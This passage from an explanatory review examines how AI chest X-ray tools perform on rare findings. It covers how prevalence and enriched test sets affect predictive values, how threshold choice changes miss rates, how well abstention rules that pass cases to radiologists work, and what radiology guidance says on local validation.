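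In 2023, *Evaluation of the clinical performance of an AI-based application* reported a considerable number of false alarms for pneumothorax from another commercial program, AI-Rad, in a group where 2.0% of patients had the condition. The researchers considered their pneumothorax results unrepresentative because prevalence was so low. Low prevalence is a good reason to distrust the sensitivity, which was based on few cases. But a prevalence of 2% is common in hospitals, and the PPV measured at that prevalence is the relevant one for them.

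A tool can also look safe because a finding is rare. *Diagnostic Performance of Artificial Intelligence in Chest Radiographs* (2024) tested a program on emergency department patients, 2.55% of whom had a lung nodule. The program's negative predictive value (NPV), the share of unflagged patients who don't have the finding, was 98.9%, but its sensitivity for nodules was only 33.3%. A program that never flagged a nodule would have an NPV of about 97.5%.

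In children, false alarms for nodules were the larger problem. *Deep learning for pediatric chest x-ray diagnosis* (2025) tested a tool made for adults on 958 children's radiographs. The tool found eight of the nine nodules but raised 61 false alarms, for a PPV of 12%. For any relevant abnormality, the AUROC was 0.94 and the PPV was 57%.

Even studies that use CT as the reference standard usually leave out some of the patients whose disease a radiograph misses. In *Diagnostic Performance of Different AI Tools for Chest Radiography* (2026), radiologists could see only 1,981 of 3,573 CT-confirmed abnormalities (55.4%) on the paired radiograph, and the researchers calculated sensitivity from those alone. This is a reasonable way to evaluate the software, since it can't find what the image doesn't show. But a tool that detected 80% of the visible abnormalities and none of the others would find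 only about 44% of all those confirmed by CT. A patient with a negative result still needs a CT if the doctor has good reason to suspect disease.

The same researchers compared two commercial tools and found that one had higher sensitivity for fractures, nodules and effusions, while the other had higher specificity. This may be only because the vendors chose different thresholds, in which case the comparison doesn't show which tool ranks patients better.

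### What enriched test sets do to PPV

Developers often test software on enriched sets, in which they deliberately include many positives. This is common in tests for regulators and in reader studies, where radiologists interpret the same images with and without the software. If 0.4% of patients have a pneumothorax, an unselected set would need about 25,000 radiographs to include 100 cases, far more than a panel of radiologists could read.

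Enrichment makes sensitivity much easier to measure, but it inflates PPV. The next table applies the sensitivity and specificity from Basar and colleagues to three prevalence levels. The last column uses the prevalences from the emergency department study.

| Finding | PPV if half the patients have it | PPV in the study | PPV at emergency department prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax | 98% | 48% | 13% (prevalence 0.38%) |
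| Fracture | 98% | 58% | 34% (1.28%) |
| Nodule or mass | 88% | 43% | 16% (2.55%) |
| Pleural effusion | 86% | 63% | 39% (9.1%) |
| Consolidation or opacity | 81% | 49% | 41% (14.29%) |

With the same program and threshold, 2% of pneumothorax flags would be false in the enriched set and 87% in the emergency department. PPV falls most for the rarest findings. Pneumothorax and fracture have the highest PPVs in the first column, but pneumothorax has the lowest in the last column.

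Abnormalities were probably somewhat more common among the patients in the middle column than among all patients who get a chest radiograph, because doctors had ordered a CT for everyone in the study. Basar and colleagues therefore warn against applying their PPVs to routine patients.

Recalculating PPV for the hospital's prevalence doesn't correct the bias from testing on textbook positives and unusually healthy negatives. Reports on enriched test sets should therefore state how the developers chose the images, as well as how many were positive.

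### Who is missed when a finding is rare

In *Who Gets Missed in the Tail?*, Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) studied which patients fall below the threshold, focusing on the rarest findings in MIMIC-CXR and the Vietnamese dataset VinDr-CXR. The VinDr-CXR test set had 1,500 images, with 56 positive labels for its five rarest findings. The MIMIC-CXR test set had 78,946 images, with 2,889 positive labels for its 13 rarest findings.

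They trained one network architecture in several ways and at first chose each threshold for the best F1 score on validation data. They then kept the scores of one model and changed only the thresholds for rare findings. The new rule catches as many cases as possible in the patient group with the lowest sensitivity, as long as PPV stays above a set minimum. The miss rate here is one minus sensitivity, for the rare findings only:

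| Dataset | Rule for the threshold | Miss rate | Flags for rare findings per 100 examinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| VinDr-CXR | Best F1 score | 47% | 4.9 |
| VinDr-CXR | PPV of at least 10% | 31% | 18.2 |
| VinDr-CXR | PPV of at least 5% | 27% | 38.9 |
| MIMIC-CXR | Best F1 score | 87% | 6.4 |
| MIMIC-CXR | PPV of at least 10% | 81% | 7.1 |
| MIMIC-CXR | PPV of at least 5% | 74% | 19.3 |

Average precision is the same for all three rules within each dataset, so it can't reveal these differences.

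The number of extra flags for each additional case found differs greatly between rules. On MIMIC-CXR, moving from the best F1 score to a 10% minimum PPV adds about 550 flags. If the average miss rates apply to all 2,889 positives, it also finds about 160 more cases, so each additional case takes about 3.4 extra flags. By the same estimate, moving from the best F1 score to a 5% minimum PPV finds about 360 more cases but adds about 10,000 flags, or 28 per case.

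On VinDr-CXR, the 5% minimum adds about 510 flags, with at least 17 more false alarms for each additional case detected. Most of the benefit comes from calcification, interstitial lung disease and consolidation, for which missed cases fell from 32 of 46 to 4.

A minimum PPV of 5% is also more permissive than a decision threshold of 5%, because PPV is the average risk among flagged patients, and those with the lowest risk are well below that average. A hospital that considers a scan worthwhile only above a 5% risk would scan many patients below that level if it used the PPV minimum instead.

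If the 47% and 27% on VinDr-CXR are plain averages over five findings, they also hide a worse combined result for the other two, pneumothorax and atelectasis. The average miss rate for those two would have risen from about 13% to 55%. Pham and colleagues report little change for pneumothorax, so most of the rise would come from atelectasis, which had only three positive images. That is too few to draw a conclusion about atelectasis, but in a plain average it carries a fifth of the weight.

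The new thresholds also helped the patient groups with the highest miss rates. On MIMIC-CXR, with the 5% minimum, the miss rate for rare findings in the worst group fell from 91% to 80% by sex, 98% to 87% by age, 95% to 88% by race and 90% to 82% by type of insurance. The model still missed about four in five or more of the rare findings in each of these groups.

The results by group on VinDr-CXR are harder to trust. The miss rate for the worse-off sex fell from 51% to 16%, which is lower than the 27% for all patients. This is probably because only 49% of the test images have a usable record of the patient's sex, so many of the missed patients aren't counted in either group. Age is missing for 69% of the test images.

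Special training helped less than the choice of threshold did. The model in the table was trained with extra weight on rare findings in small patient groups. On MIMIC-CXR, its miss rate was 74%, compared with 73% for a model trained with ordinary asymmetric loss under the same 5% rule. GroupDRO, a training method that concentrates on the worst-performing group, had the highest mean average precision on VinDr-CXR, but it still missed 54% of the rare positives with thresholds set by F1 score.

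### Passing uncertain radiographs to a radiologist

Some researchers try to reduce both kinds of error by letting the classifier abstain. Aperstein, Tzahar and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-pathology Chest X-ray Classification with Rejection Mechanisms*, measure uncertainty with the entropy of the predicted probability p:

H(p) = −p × log(p) − (1 − p) × log(1 − p)

Entropy is highest at a probability of 50%, where it is 0.69, and falls to zero at 0% and 100%. If the entropy exceeds a set limit, a radiologist rather than the software decides about that finding.

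The first results, for four findings, were mixed. On MIMIC-CXR, the classifier abstained on 0.9% to 3.0% of cases, depending on the finding, and AUROC for the rest rose by at most about 0.005. On ChestX-ray14, it abstained on 25% to 46% of cases, and AUROC fell for three of the four findings. For consolidation, a radiologist would have had to read the 43% of cases on which the classifier abstained, and AUROC for the rest fell from 0.73 to 0.68.

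A revised version appeared in *Scientific Reports* in 2026 with better results. Yesil (2026), in *AI Refuses Unclear Chest X-Rays to Cut Errors*, reports that the classifier withheld 30% of its predictions on ChestX-ray14. Balanced error on the other 70% was 25% to 36% lower than before, which raised balanced accuracy by 0.07 to 0.09. Balanced error is the average of the miss rate and the false positive rate. *Selective Multipathology Chest X-Ray Classification via Rejection Mechanisms* (ApartsinProjects, 2026), the researchers' summary of a manuscript from June, gives a range of 0.04 to 0.09 for the rise in balanced accuracy and reports that the benefit also appeared on MIMIC-CXR and PadChest.

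These gains apply only to the predictions the classifier kept. Whether patients receive fewer wrong results depends on how well radiologists judge the difficult 30%. Radiologists may also save little work, because 30% of predictions can involve far more than 30% of radiographs. If the classifier abstained independently on each of four findings, 1 − 0.7⁴ = 76% of radiographs would need a radiologist to check at least one finding. Uncertain predictions probably cluster in the same images, so the true share would be lower, but it can't be below 30%.

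Entropy is also a poor guide to which patients to pass on when a finding is rare. A patient with a 10% probability of pneumothorax has an entropy of 0.33. Aperstein and colleagues used limits between 0.58 and 0.69, so their rule would treat this patient as a confident "no", even though the patient should have a scan at a decision threshold of 5%. Even the lowest limit passes on only patients with probabilities between about 27% and 73%, a range that well-calibrated probabilities for a rare finding seldom reach. It would make more sense to pass on patients whose risk is close to the decision threshold.

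*An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction* (Lopez, Shamout and Rudner, 2026) reports that models combining several kinds of clinical data often assigned low confidence to correct predictions and high confidence to wrong ones, especially for under-represented conditions, and that overall metrics could hide this. The chest X-ray model *AdURA-Net* (2026) can answer "uncertain" as well as "positive" or "negative". Its confident answers were right 95.3% of the time, but it labelled only 46.8% of the uncertain cases as uncertain.

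Abstaining can also create false alarms. The emergency department program marks some results as doubtful, and the finding was real in 50% of these results for nodules, but only 17% for opacities and 11% for pneumothorax. Doubtful results for nodules therefore deserve much more attention than those for pneumothorax.

### What radiology guidance recommends

Kocak and colleagues recommend reporting PPV and NPV when prevalence and decision thresholds matter, as in screening and triage, but warn against applying these values to a population with a different prevalence. The variation between the four hospitals in Turkey and Bulgaria strongly supports this warning. In its 2025 practice recommendations, the European Society of Medical Imaging Informatics advises hospitals to validate software locally and adjust thresholds to the clinical task.

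The advice on F1 is less convincing. Kocak and colleagues suggest the F1 score for judging performance at a fixed threshold on imbalanced data. On MIMIC-CXR, thresholds with the best F1 score missed 87% of the rare positives, and flagging slightly more X-rays would have found many more of them. Because F1 ignores the harm of a missed case, a hospital shouldn't use it to set a threshold for a dangerous finding.

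Local validation is good advice, but for rare findings it requires many patients with a reliable diagnosis. The test of hChestXR included 21 pneumothoraces and found a sensitivity of 90%, with a 95% confidence interval from 71% to 97%. A hospital would need around 140 cases to narrow the interval to about five percentage points either way. To find that many, it would need about 6,200 patients at a prevalence of 2.2%, or about 36,000 at the emergency department's 0.38%.

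Measuring false alarms takes much less work than measuring missed patients. For a PPV near 50%, checking about 380 flagged radiographs gives an equally precise estimate. At the rate hChestXR flagged pneumothorax, the software would need to read about 9,000 radiographs to produce that many flags, but staff would need to check only the 380. A hospital could do this within months of installing the software and still know little about the patients the software misses.

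Access to the scores would help with both tasks. Staff could focus their checks on unflagged radiographs that scored just below the threshold, where missed cases are most likely, and on a random sample of the rest. They could also test calibration and try other thresholds, which Basar and colleagues could not do because they had only the program's yes-or-no answers for their analysis.
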